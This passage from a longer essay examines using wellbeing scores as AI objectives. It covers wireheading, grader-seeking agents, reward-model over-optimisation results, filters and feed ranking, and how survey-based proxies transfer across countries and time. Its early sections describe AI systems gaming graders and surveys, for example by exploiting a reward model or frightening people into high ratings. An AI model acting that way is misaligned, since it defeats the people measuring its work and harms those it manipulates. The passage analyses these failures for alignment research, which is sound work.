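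Direct stimulation of pleasure is a harder case, because people really do feel more pleasure. The term "wireheading" comes from wiring an electrode into the brain's pleasure centres, and now also covers drugs and other shortcuts. The AI Safety Book cites Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each. For an AI told to increase happiness, the simplest method might be to raise the pleasure in every one of them directly. Most people dislike that idea, but theories of wellbeing differ on whether it would make people better off, as they do on the experience machine, and a more accurate proxy wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

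### Agents that aim at a grader's approval

Some alignment researchers go further and argue that nobody should build an agent whose main aim is to get high marks from a grader. They give the example of a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could raise him to want to do whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, or she could raise him to want to work hard and behave well.

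At first the two boys act alike. But the mother is attracted to the gym teacher and unknowingly gives slightly higher marks to plans that involve him, so the boy who wants her approval starts spending time near the gym. If that boy became far more intelligent than his mother, he might discover an argument, or even a pattern of scribbles on a blackboard, that made her give any plan an absurdly high mark, even one unrelated to schoolwork. The other boy would have no reason to look for such a thing.

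The argument is about what a finished agent is trying to do, and it doesn't settle whether developers may use a grader during training. It applies even if the agent never breaks into a computer to change its score, because the grader could be a formula inside the agent's own planning. It also applies to simple goals. An agent that wants a high score from a diamond-counting model will look for things the model miscounts as diamonds. A better theory of wellbeing would therefore solve other problems but not this one.

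One reply is to improve the grader as the agent improves, on the grounds that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. That is often true of honest plans, but it is much less clear for plans designed to exploit the grader's weaknesses, and an agent whose only goal is a high score has a strong incentive to design such plans. Another suggestion is to let the agent accept any plan above a certain score, but many bad plans might also score that high.

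A more promising reply limits the search. An agent could start with a collection of plans of the kind people make, and pick at random from the best-scoring 1%. No plan is then more than 100 times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the whole collection. If one in a million of the plans is disastrous, the chance of picking a disastrous one is at most one in 10,000, however badly the grader misjudges them. The collection is hard to choose, though. Random sequences of actions would contain almost nothing useful, and plans that people already make might not include the ones that would justify using a powerful AI.

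Supporters of the argument accept that people often rely on fallible judgement without disaster. Someone choosing between three research projects may undervalue one because they were in a bad mood, with little harm done. The danger grows with the number and variety of plans under consideration. The argument is therefore convincing for an AI that searches everything it could possibly do for the highest wellbeing score, but much weaker for one that compares a few ordinary policies. The recommended alternative is an AI that cares about people's lives directly. This depends on training that can turn a learned concept into a motive, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

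### Over-optimisation in language models

Chatbot developers have met this problem in practice because they train models on learned rewards. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 series. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels, and then optimised language models to score well on the proxies.

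They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score went on rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in gold score was close to

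best-of-*n*: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting point at *d* = α/β, so going twice as far as the best stopping point wipes out the entire gain. The researchers chose this curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

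Gao and colleagues think most of the fall comes from answers drifting away from the kind the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the language model will then ramble. Random noise cannot explain the fall, because in the formula for noisy scores the true value always rises with the score.

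Bigger proxies and more data helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than guessing. A larger language model didn't exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. In these experiments, the penalty on KL divergence only had the effect of stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model.

Retraining the proxy on fresh labels as the language model changes should also help. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of training into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the gold score, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

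Some newer methods train directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well when GPT-4 judged the answers. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality.

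More data allows more optimisation, but not much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the two are related. In their mathematical model, the true values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons between answers. If K is the permitted KL divergence and *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question, the gain is at most roughly

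σ√(2 × min{K, log(*p*M)})

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is smaller, the developer could safely optimise harder, but if log(*p*M) is smaller, harder optimisation cannot help and may do harm. In best-of-*n* sampling, the number of candidate answers can therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The researchers tested the prediction using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each proxy could produce. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M accounted for 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. If *p* is ignored, the formula implies that 500 times as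 much data raises the limit by only about 40%. The pattern held when the researchers flipped about a third of the labels to imitate human inconsistency.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising a learned reward is much like picking the best of many random draws with imperfect information, so the example of 1,000 options is a better guide to real systems than it might seem. But a gold model is a stand-in for people, and Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. In a wellbeing version, the gold standard would be survey answers, and an AI that frightened everyone into answering 10 would get the maximum score.

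### When the result would be catastrophic

Most recorded cases of this kind have been harmless, such as a chatbot giving long answers. Marklund and colleagues try to establish when the outcome would be catastrophic. They compare a robot that moves at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal. The random robot falls over and leaves the world as it was, while the superintelligent one rearranges the world into something people wouldn't recognise. They conclude that catastrophe requires competence, and define it as any result worse than a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper, describes such an AI as undoing the benefits that human activity has already produced.

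Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about human preferences an objective must contain before a fully capable agent can pursue it safely. In the simplest version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. A share *s* of outcomes is safe, and the agent can reach only a share *p* of them, but nobody knows in advance which. For the agent to end up in a safe outcome with a probability of at least *v*, where *v* is greater than *s*, the developer must supply at least

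(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*s*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*))] bits

The factor 1/*p* appears because the agent might be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective has to identify a long list of alternatives.

If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is reachable, and *v* is 0.5, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Developers routinely use far more data. Marklund and colleagues have much rarer safe outcomes in mind. They suggest that specifying one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. So the pessimistic conclusion depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which is an input to the theorem.

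The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about the value of any other. A wellbeing proxy is useful only because this assumption is false. Someone who knows that one famine is bad can infer that the next one will be too. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because a group may be as difficult to reach as any single outcome in it. That is plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones, such as all the outcomes that leave people healthy and free, because a capable agent could almost always find some way to reach one of them.

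The same paper contains a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even an objective with very little information can make things better if the agent optimises it only weakly. The researchers recommend limiting how hard the agent optimises, and suggest that it could also keep learning what people want while it works.

### Many requirements instead of one score

A developer could also stop trying to put everything into a single score. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose treating alignment as a matter of passing many separate requirements, including ones the AI has never seen. Each requirement has a way of measuring failure (the loss), a set of situations to measure it in, and a threshold τ for how much failure is acceptable. The aim is to minimise

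P(average loss on a randomly drawn requirement > τ)

Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. One model may predict human steering on wide, empty roads slightly better than another but be worse at avoiding rare hazards. Because hazards hardly affect the average, the more dangerous model gets the better score. If safety and steering are separate requirements, good steering on empty roads cannot make up for hitting a pedestrian, and a model gains nothing by improving on a requirement it already meets. For wellbeing, one requirement might be that users of a companion chatbot don't see less of their friends, and another that its medical advice is accurate. Raising reported happiness would not make up for failing either.

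An evaluator can also use the framework to check an AI that is already trained. The evaluator draws requirements at random from the full collection, tests each one on fresh examples, and accepts the AI only if it passes them all. By the paper's formulas, an AI that misses more than 5% of the requirements by more than 0.1, on a loss scale from 0 to 1, has at most a 5% chance of passing a check of 120 requirements with 35 examples each (4,200 tests in all). This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the AI works inside.

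Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove that a developer can train a system to meet all the training requirements. The method trains a series of models, giving more weight each time to requirements that earlier models failed, and then picks one at random each time the system is used. The proof assumes that some single model could meet every requirement by some margin, and that ordinary training reliably finds a good model for any set of weights. They don't prove the framework's central idea, that success on the training requirements carries over to new ones.

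Thresholds remove much of the incentive to push any one measure to an extreme. They don't settle who writes the requirements, and thousands of near-duplicate requirements could all omit the same thing. The 5% of requirements that an approved AI may fail could include the one that matters most. The check also covers only a fixed set of situations, and an AI that acts on a large scale may create situations in which nobody has tested it.

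### Blocking low-scoring actions

The artificial conscience in the AI Safety Book uses a wellbeing score in a more limited way, subtracting a penalty γ from actions whose predicted wellbeing falls below τ. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues tested this kind of filter in Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text-based adventure games in which they had labelled the player's possible actions as morally good or bad. The filter made agents behave less immorally without lowering their game scores. It used a model that recognised immoral actions, not one that predicted wellbeing, so the experiment is better evidence for filtering than for wellbeing proxies.

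A filter avoids the worst of over-optimisation because the agent gets nothing for raising wellbeing above the threshold, so the agent has no reason to stimulate anyone's brain or influence surveys. The AI Safety Book adds that an independent model can catch faults in the agent it screens, which retraining the agent to be more ethical would not do.

However, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. If γ is 10 and a harmful action is worth 12 to the agent, while the best harmless one is worth 1, the agent will still choose the harmful action, because it is worth 2 after the penalty. A developer can forbid low-scoring actions outright, but then errors in the filter matter more. Suppose the filter catches 99% of harmful plans, and a capable agent finds 1,000 harmful plans that would each earn more than any harmless one. About ten will get past the filter, and the agent will choose one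 of them, even if it doesn't know that the filter exists. A filter that checks actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up slowly, such as a thousand small nudges that each make a user sleep a few minutes less.

### Feeds ranked by predicted satisfaction

Social media companies already rank content partly with models trained on user surveys. YouTube explained in a 2021 company blog post that it asks some viewers to give a video they have watched one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict their answers. It holds back some of the real answers to test the model.

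The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users a broader question, whether posts were good or bad for the world, and had trained a model to predict which ones they would call bad. Showing those posts less often reduced objectionable material, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company then adopted a milder version that left more objectionable posts in people's feeds and didn't reduce visits.

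This use partly limits over-optimisation because the system, much like best-of-*n* sampling, only chooses among existing posts and videos and cannot create one to exploit the model. But millions of creators can see what the ranking favours and make more of it, so over time they do part of the search for high-scoring content. The label is also narrow, because a viewer can give five stars to each of forty videos and still regret the evening, which no survey about a single video would record. A feed can also change what its users enjoy, and so change the answers that later models learn from.

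Facebook's experience shows a different weakness. The model apparently worked as intended, but the company reduced its influence because it conflicted with another goal. When a wellbeing score is one part of a larger objective, its weight limits how much it can protect people.

### Return on flourishing

Ruan and colleagues would leave the decision to people. Their "return on flourishing" compares the change in flourishing that a project causes with the resources it uses:

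RoF = ΔF / C

They offer it as a decision aid, not a universal reward function, and the safeguards they attach to it would make little sense for an AI that simply maximised the ratio.

A project needs a positive return to be approved, but that is not enough. The gain must be measured against what would have happened without the project. No important dimension of flourishing may fall below an agreed minimum, and no group may suffer an unacceptable loss. The result must also hold under different weights, measures and time periods, and the project must do at least as well as any feasible alternative.

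In their invented example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs over twelve months, using departments still waiting for it as a comparison. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers report less autonomy, less financial security and less meaning in their work. These results would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the proposed rules, the company would have to redesign the project, for example by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through better pay, and test it again.

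These rules guard against several of the failures above. A project that looks good only because of one faulty measure is likely to fail when evaluators change the measure, and large gains in one area cannot hide losses in another. People also compare a handful of projects, not millions, so they are less likely to select one that scores well because of an error in the measure.

The ratio also favours small, cheap projects. A project that produces 10 units of flourishing at a cost of 1 has a return of 10, while one that produces 1,000 units at a cost of 200 has a return of only 5. The first would rank higher, although the second does a hundred times as much good. Managers who want approval can also manipulate the measures. Ruan and colleagues want to combine surveys with records such as sickness absence, and they warn that these records are ambiguous. Absence may fall because people are healthier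 or because they are afraid to stay at home. They would keep individual answers confidential, which makes it harder for an employer to pressure particular workers, but the employer could still pressure all of them. Nobody has yet tried the method in a real company.

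## Whether a proxy from one population holds for another

Suppose a company trained a wellbeing proxy on surveys of its British staff, then used it to score conditions at a factory in Kenya, where nobody had filled in a survey. Whether the scores were valid would depend on how the two groups differ.

### Three kinds of difference

Call a person's circumstances *x*, their wellbeing *w* and their survey answer *r*. If circumstances affect the answer only through wellbeing, then

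P(*r* | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *w*) × P(*w* | *x*)

where the sum runs over every possible level of wellbeing. A model trained on surveys learns the left-hand side for population A, and someone then uses it on population B.

The two populations may differ only in their circumstances, so that P(*x* | A) ≠ P(*x* | B). Suppose 10% of people are unemployed in A and 30% in B, and in both places the unemployed average 5.5 for life satisfaction and everyone else 7.5. The overall average is then 7.3 in A and 6.9 in B. A researcher can work out B's average without asking anyone in B how satisfied they are, by reweighting the answers from A. Each unemployed person counts 0.3/0.1 = 3 times, and everyone else counts 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 times. In general, a person's weight is P(*x* | B)/P(*x* | A). Reweighting fails when some people in B live in circumstances that nobody in A shares, because A has no answers from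 such people to reweight.

Survey researchers use a similar method when respondents drop out. The Global Flourishing Study surveys the same people every year in 22 countries and Hong Kong, which together hold about two-thirds of the world's population. In the second wave, 62% of the first wave's respondents took part, ranging from 23.5% in Hong Kong to 90.5% in mainland China. The study estimates each person's chance of staying and weights those who stayed by the inverse of that chance, so someone with a one-in-four chance counts four times (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026, *Cohort update*). This works if the facts the study has recorded explain who leaves, but not if people leave because of misery that their earlier answers didn't reveal.

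Concept shift is harder to repair. Here P(*w* | *x*, A) ≠ P(*w* | *x*, B), so the same circumstances go with different levels of wellbeing in the two populations. For example, losing a job may be much worse in B if only A has unemployment benefits. Reweighting the data from A can't correct for this, because every unemployed person in A had benefits. The developer must either collect new labels from B or add access to benefits to *x* and train on places that differ in it.

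People in countries A and B may also use the scale differently, so that P(*r* | *w*, A) ≠ P(*r* | *w*, B). Two people whose lives are going equally well may answer 7 and 9 because one grew up thinking of 7 as a high mark. New labels from B would let the model predict B's answers correctly, but an AI comparing the two countries would still conclude that the people who answer 7 are worse off. To correct this, researchers need questions with the same right answer for everyone.

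A survey records only *x* and *r*. If unemployed people in B rate their wellbeing a point lower than unemployed people in A, the data alone can't show whether unemployment is worse for people in B or whether they give lower ratings for the same level of wellbeing. An AI deciding where to send help would need to know which is true.

### Testing for measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that equal answers indicate equal wellbeing in every group. Researchers usually test it with a set of questions about the same thing. They assume that a person's answer to question *j* in group *g* is

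*r* = τ + λη + ε

where η is the person's underlying wellbeing, λ is how strongly the answer rises with it, τ is the answer someone would give at η = 0, and ε is noise. Both τ and λ can differ by question and by group.

The test adds restrictions one at a time and checks after each one whether the model fits the answers noticeably worse. It starts by requiring only that the same questions belong together in each group (configural invariance). Then it requires equal λ (metric), equal τ (scalar) and finally equal amounts of noise (strict). Metric invariance is enough to compare how wellbeing relates to something like income in each group, but comparing the groups' average wellbeing requires scalar invariance.

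Romano, Ferro and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement Invariance of the Flourishing Scale*, ran this test on 74,501 Canadian secondary school students, and the scale passed every step across genders, school years and ethnic groups. *Psychometric properties of the Spanish version of the Flourishing Scale* compared men and women in Honduras. The comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.943 to 0.939, 0.932 and 0.930 as the restrictions tightened. Each drop was below 0.01, which usually counts as a pass. But another measure, of misfit, started at 0.102, and good models score below 0.08, so the model fitted rather poorly even before the restrictions tightened.

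The test detects only differences that affect some questions more than others. If everyone in a country marks every question a point lower out of modesty, and each answer tracks wellbeing about equally strongly, the model still fits well and the questions pass. The lower marks are then counted as lower wellbeing. The test also needs several questions, so it doesn't work on a single life-satisfaction rating, the label most of the survey models use.

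### Asking everyone about the same circle

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured scale use more directly. They asked about 3,350 American online workers to rate their lives on a slider from 0 to 100, and to use the same slider for calibration questions, such as how dark a circle is. Everyone saw the same circles, so differences in the ratings say something about how people use the slider. Each person's answers were close to a straight-line function of the average person's:

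answer of person *i* = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ × average answer

The shifter *a*ᵢ moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the stretcher *b*ᵢ spreads them out or squeezes them together. Someone with *a* = −10 and *b* = 1 gives 60 where the average person gives 70.

About three-fifths of the variation in how people used the scale was common to all kinds of question. People differed in how widely they spread their answers (the stretcher) and in how high or low they placed them (the shifter). When they answered again about seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher persisted, and about half of the variation in the shifter. After Benjamin and colleagues removed differences in scale use and random errors, the variance of the wellbeing answers fell by more than half, so a good part of the apparent inequality in wellbeing came from how people marked the scale.

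Differences in scale use matter less for comparing groups than for comparing individuals. Scale use differed much more within demographic groups than between them, and differences within a large group mostly average out. Adjusting for scale use hardly changed how life satisfaction varied with demographics, but it changed several results for anxiety. This is because groups used the slider similarly for things rated around 70, which is close to the average for life satisfaction, but differently for things rated around 55. A country whose average is near the middle of the scale may therefore be harder to compare than one where most people answer 7 or 8 out of 10.

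More reassuringly, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that most respondents treated the steps of the scale as equal or nearly equal, and that the exceptions had little to do with age, income or other traits. The two findings are compatible, because someone can space their answers evenly and still place them all a point lower than everyone else would.

Neither study compared countries, though shared habits could shift a whole population's answers in the same direction. Benjamin and colleagues cite one suggestive result, that a country's average wellbeing answers are related to its schools' pass mark. A shift like this does not affect an AI's comparison of two policies within one country, because it changes both scores equally, but it could badly distort a decision about which country to help.

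### Language models in 64 countries

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) published the final version of the experiment in which language models predicted people's life satisfaction from written profiles. They tested two open models (Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) and two closed ones (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) on all 64,000 people in the sample. For comparison, they trained a linear regression on 80% of the respondents and tested it on the rest.

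The regression's predictions were off by 1.37 points on average. The language models' average errors ranged from 1.57 points, for GPT and Llama, to 1.80, for Gemma. Gemma was hardly better than predicting the average for everyone, which would have given an error of about 1.8 if the answers had followed a bell curve. The preprint *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* gives Gemma's average prediction as 6.0, a point below the real average, and this constant offset accounts for part of its error.

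The regression had an advantage because it had learned from answers given in the same countries, while the language models had learned only from text. The comparison is therefore good evidence that local labels help, but it doesn't show how well a regression trained in some countries would do in others.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues estimated how much higher or lower people in each country rated their lives than Americans with the same recorded characteristics. These country effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 in the survey but mostly fell between −0.5 and +0.5 in the models' predictions, and Llama's stayed within 0.2 of zero. Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians rated their lives well above what their circumstances suggested, but the models' predicted effects for those countries were near zero or negative. The models made little use of the country, even though the profiles named it.

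A country effect can come from concept shift, from scale use or from circumstances that the survey missed. If some of Mexico's advantage comes from people rating their lives more generously, a proxy for wellbeing should exclude that part. The models were still wrong, since their task was to predict the answers, but they may have been less wrong about how well people's lives were going. One of the lowest scores is also doubtful. Powdthavee analysed the same survey wave in 2026 and found that many Iraqis had nearly identical answers for income and life satisfaction, which looks more like a data error than a real pattern.

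The error in the income slope is harder to excuse. Life satisfaction rose more steeply with income in less developed countries than in more developed ones, but all four models predicted almost the same slope in both. An AI relying on them would undervalue extra income in less developed countries, where it was associated with larger differences in satisfaction.

The models also made bigger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from rich countries, which is plausible. Powdthavee found that answers vary more among poorer people, and varied answers are harder for any model to predict. This could also contribute to the larger errors in poor countries, though it wouldn't explain the identical income slopes.

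### Unicorns, dinosaurs and a partial repair

To find out how the models generalise, the researchers invented causes of wellbeing. They wrote fake research papers reporting, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They also chose five phrases that the papers never mentioned, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles, and ordered them by similarity of meaning between the unicorn and dinosaur phrases. They then gave models the papers and asked them to rate people whose profiles included one of the seven phrases.

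Predictions from GPT, Gemma and Llama changed smoothly from one end of the series to the other. This trend reversed when the papers reported the opposite effects, and it did not appear when the papers were on unrelated topics. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction as the other models' predictions, but too little to distinguish from chance.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that language models rely on similarity of wording rather than understanding. Their experiment is better evidence that the models rely on wording than that they lack understanding, because nobody knows how befriending a riddling creature affects life satisfaction, and guessing from the most similar known case is reasonable. Guessing this way becomes a problem when real evidence conflicts with the associations in text. For example, people write a great deal about education as a route to a good life, and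 the models overstated its effect. They understated the importance of feeling free to choose how to live, which was strongly linked to satisfaction in the survey.

The researchers also tried to correct Claude's prediction that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied as Americans, or more so, although their survey answers were much lower. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt stating that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan countries, Claude's predictions for all four fell below its predictions for the United States but remained too high. The sentence also changed predictions for places it didn't mention, including Latin America, Japan and Canada, and altered how much weight Claude gave to individual characteristics. The correction still relied on local labels, because the information in the sentence came from surveys in Africa.

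These models are now old, and Powdthavee's study of six 2026 models offers a partial update. In most countries, poorer people's answers are more spread out than richer people's, but the size of this gap varies. Across 65 countries, the rank correlation between the actual and predicted gaps was between 0.54 and 0.80, depending on the model. The newer models' predictions evidently reflect some national differences, but not well enough to replace a survey. The main analysis covers the spread of answers, not national averages, so it doesn't show whether newer models still place Mexico and Ethiopia too close to the United States.

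The 2025 and 2026 studies measure the effect of income differently, so the models' bias may not have changed direction between them. The 2025 figures, which hold health, employment and other facts constant, show older models underestimating the effect. The 2026 figures, which compare the simple averages of income groups, show newer models slightly overestimating it.

### Agreement between three rich countries

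Oparina and colleagues provide the best evidence that the same things predict wellbeing in different places. They first gave their models every available variable from surveys in Germany, Britain and the United States, and money seemed to matter much more in the United States. When they used nearly the same variables for each country, that difference largely disappeared, so it came mostly from which questions the surveys asked. Most of the important predictors were then the same in all three countries: health, income, marital status, employment, home ownership and age.

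Some differences remained. Sex and ethnicity were important only in the United States, and education mattered there and in Germany but not in Britain.

The samples contain more than a million people, so the results for these three countries are precise, but a claim about the world would rest on a sample of three countries. If a pattern failed in a quarter of all countries, three countries picked at random would still all show it 42% of the time. These three were not picked at random, and all are rich democracies with long-established welfare systems. Oparina and colleagues also trained a separate model for each country, and two models can identify the same factors as important while giving the same person different scores.

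Predictors of life satisfaction can differ even between rich countries. In Germany, Britain and the United States, life satisfaction falls until middle age and then rises. Choi, Joshanloo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Key Predictors of Life Satisfaction*, studied 14,101 South Koreans surveyed between 2006 and 2017 and found no rise after 60. Married people were no more satisfied than single people, but this comparison doesn't adjust for age, and single people are usually younger. The Korean survey also asked people to place their lives on a ladder, whereas the German and British surveys asked directly how satisfied they were.

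A proxy trained in Britain would overrate the lives of many older Koreans if it relied on age. About 40% of Koreans over 65 live in relative poverty, so a model given each person's income might do much better. Some of what looks like concept shift is a difference in circumstances that the developer did not record.

### Flourishing in 22 places

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of countries. In its first wave, 202,898 people in 21 countries and Hong Kong answered twelve questions, two for each of VanderWeele's six domains. Across all the places, the average score was 7.34 for married people and 6.85 for divorced people, and 7.20 for employees and 6.51 for unemployed people.

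Indonesia had the highest national average on this index (8.10) and Japan the lowest (5.89). Nigeria (7.37) and Kenya (7.28) scored higher than the United States (7.11). By this measure, Claude's original guess that Nigerians and Kenyans were doing about as well as Americans was roughly right, and the correction would have made it worse. The other survey had asked only about life satisfaction. A developer who wants to correct a proxy for Africa must first decide which measure it should match.

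The ranking also depends on what the index includes. Without the two questions about financial worries, Brazil rises from 15th to 9th and India from 19th to 12th. Japan is last either way, but Benjamin and colleagues found that groups differ in how they use the part of the scale where Japan's average lies. The gap between Japan and Indonesia may therefore partly reflect how Japanese respondents use the scale.

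*The psychometric network of individual flourishing* (Zambelli, Tse and colleagues, 2025) uses the same data to examine how the twelve answers relate to one another. Of the 66 pairs of answers, 51 were clearly linked, all positively, after the researchers allowed for the other ten answers. But a model with separate links for each country fitted better than one with the same links everywhere. With 200,000 respondents, even trivial differences between countries would favour separate models, so the size of the differences matters more than which model fits better.

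The correlation between mental health and life satisfaction varied widely between countries, with an average of about 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.19. If these countries were a fair sample of the world, the correlation in a new country could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.84. The correlation between the two questions about money worries varied less between countries, with an average of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which gives a range of roughly 0.58 to 0.89.

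Some of these differences reflect things other than wellbeing. In Hong Kong, the answers to different questions had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.46 in the United States and 0.23 in Kenya. The parts of life may be more closely connected in Hong Kong, but the same pattern would appear if many people there each gave one number for nearly every question. Earlier interviews found that people in the different countries understood the questions in broadly the same way.

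### Common ingredients, local weights

There is strong but limited evidence that wellbeing has common components across populations. Good health, close relationships and having work are each associated with higher reported wellbeing in most of the places researchers have studied. Ideas of flourishing also seem to be similar across nations. *Cross-national variation in how members of the community define flourishing mental health* reports that when people in five nations chose and ranked the statements that best described flourishing, the rankings were much the same in each nation. No statement had majority support, so views varied more within nations than between them. However, the statements came from existing questionnaires, so the rankings can't reveal a local component that researchers had left out.

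The main argument for local components is that income, age and mental health relate to life satisfaction differently in different countries, while a single score has to give each one a weight. How much this limits a proxy depends on its role. A filter that blocks advice to touch an exposed plug can work anywhere, because electric shocks are bad for people everywhere. But an AI that chooses between retraining and parks relies on the weights, and weights learned in Britain could lead it to the wrong choice in Kenya.

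Fortunately, a developer may not need many local labels. A standard way to combine local and foreign evidence gives the local estimate a weight of

*v* / (*v* + *e*²)

where *v* is how much the true value varies between countries (its variance) and *e* is the standard error of the local estimate. For the link between mental health and life satisfaction, *v* is 0.19², and a random sample of 100 people gives an *e* of about 0.08. The local estimate then gets about 85% of the weight, and the average of all the other countries gets only 15%. A hundred local answers are worth more than 200,000 foreign ones when countries differ this much. They still wouldn't show whether people there mark harshly, so the developer should include some calibration questions.

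Small-scale societies, where people live by foraging or herding and rarely use money, would be the hardest test because all three kinds of difference could be extreme. National surveys include few people who live this way, so there are almost no responses to weight more heavily. Income may be a poor measure of how well a family eats, and a scale from 0 to 10 may mean little to someone who never went to school. New labels would help only if researchers first learned from the people themselves which questions were worth asking.

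## Whether a proxy from one period holds later

People living in the same place at different times can differ as much as people living in different places. Suppose a developer trained a proxy on British surveys from 2025, and an AI was still using it in 2060. By then, people might rate their lives more strictly, so that a 7 meant a better life than it did in 2025. The same circumstances might also affect them differently. For example, losing a job might hurt less if most people had stopped working. Their idea of a good life might change too, so that they cared less about achievement and more about company.

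The developer could use new surveys to learn how circumstances relate to answers in 2060, but not whether a 7 in 2060 is better than a 7 in 2025, or whether an AI ought to adopt people's new idea of a good life.

### A standard that moves

The simplest model of changing answers treats a report as wellbeing minus a standard:

*r* = *w* − *s*

Here *w* is a person's wellbeing in points, and *s* is the rise since the first survey in the standard by which people judge their lives. In an invented country, half the people are poor and half are rich. Over fifty years, everyone's wellbeing and the standard both rise by 3 points.

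| Invented country | Wellbeing | Rise in standard | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half, 1960 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Richer half, 1960 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Poorer half, 2010 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Richer half, 2010 | 11 | 3 | 8 |

The average report is 7 in both years. Wellbeing can pass 10 because only the answers have to fit on the scale.

Suppose living conditions fully determine wellbeing in this country, and a developer trains a proxy to predict reports from those conditions. If the data come from a single year, the proxy correctly learns that an improvement that raises wellbeing by one point should raise the score by one point. If the data are only the two national averages, it learns that conditions make no difference. If the developer pools all four groups without recording the year, the best-fitting line has a slope of 4/13, so the same one-point improvement raises the score by only about 0.31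 points.

Recording the year corrects the slope, because the proxy then compares rich and poor people who share a standard. But this doesn't help with improvements that reach everyone at once. If part of the gain came from wiping out smallpox, nobody in the 2010 survey is still exposed to the disease, so the proxy can only estimate the effect by comparing the two years. Since reports stayed flat, the estimated effect is zero.

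Something like this may have happened in real surveys. At any one time, richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people, and richer countries more than poorer ones. Yet in many countries, average satisfaction has stayed roughly the same through decades of economic growth. This is called the Easterlin paradox, after Richard Easterlin, though some economists dispute that the averages are flat.

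Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, set out two explanations. Let *c* be a person's circumstances, *c̄* the standard they compare them with, *h* the satisfaction they feel, and *f* the way they turn that feeling into a number:

hedonic treadmill: report = *f*(*h*(*c*, *c̄*))

rescaling: report = *f*(*h*(*c*), *c̄*)

Under the treadmill explanation, a rising standard makes people feel less satisfied with the same circumstances, so progress leaves them no happier. A proxy that learned this would be right, at least about how people feel. Under the rescaling explanation, people feel better but rate their satisfaction more strictly, so the same proxy would be badly wrong. Both explanations predict the same answers, and Prati and Senik say that no study has definitively distinguished between them.

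Both could also be true of the same person. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* gives the example of someone in a Covid lockdown who practises gratitude for not being ill. They now compare their life with a worse alternative, so they rate it more generously, but the exercise also makes them feel better.

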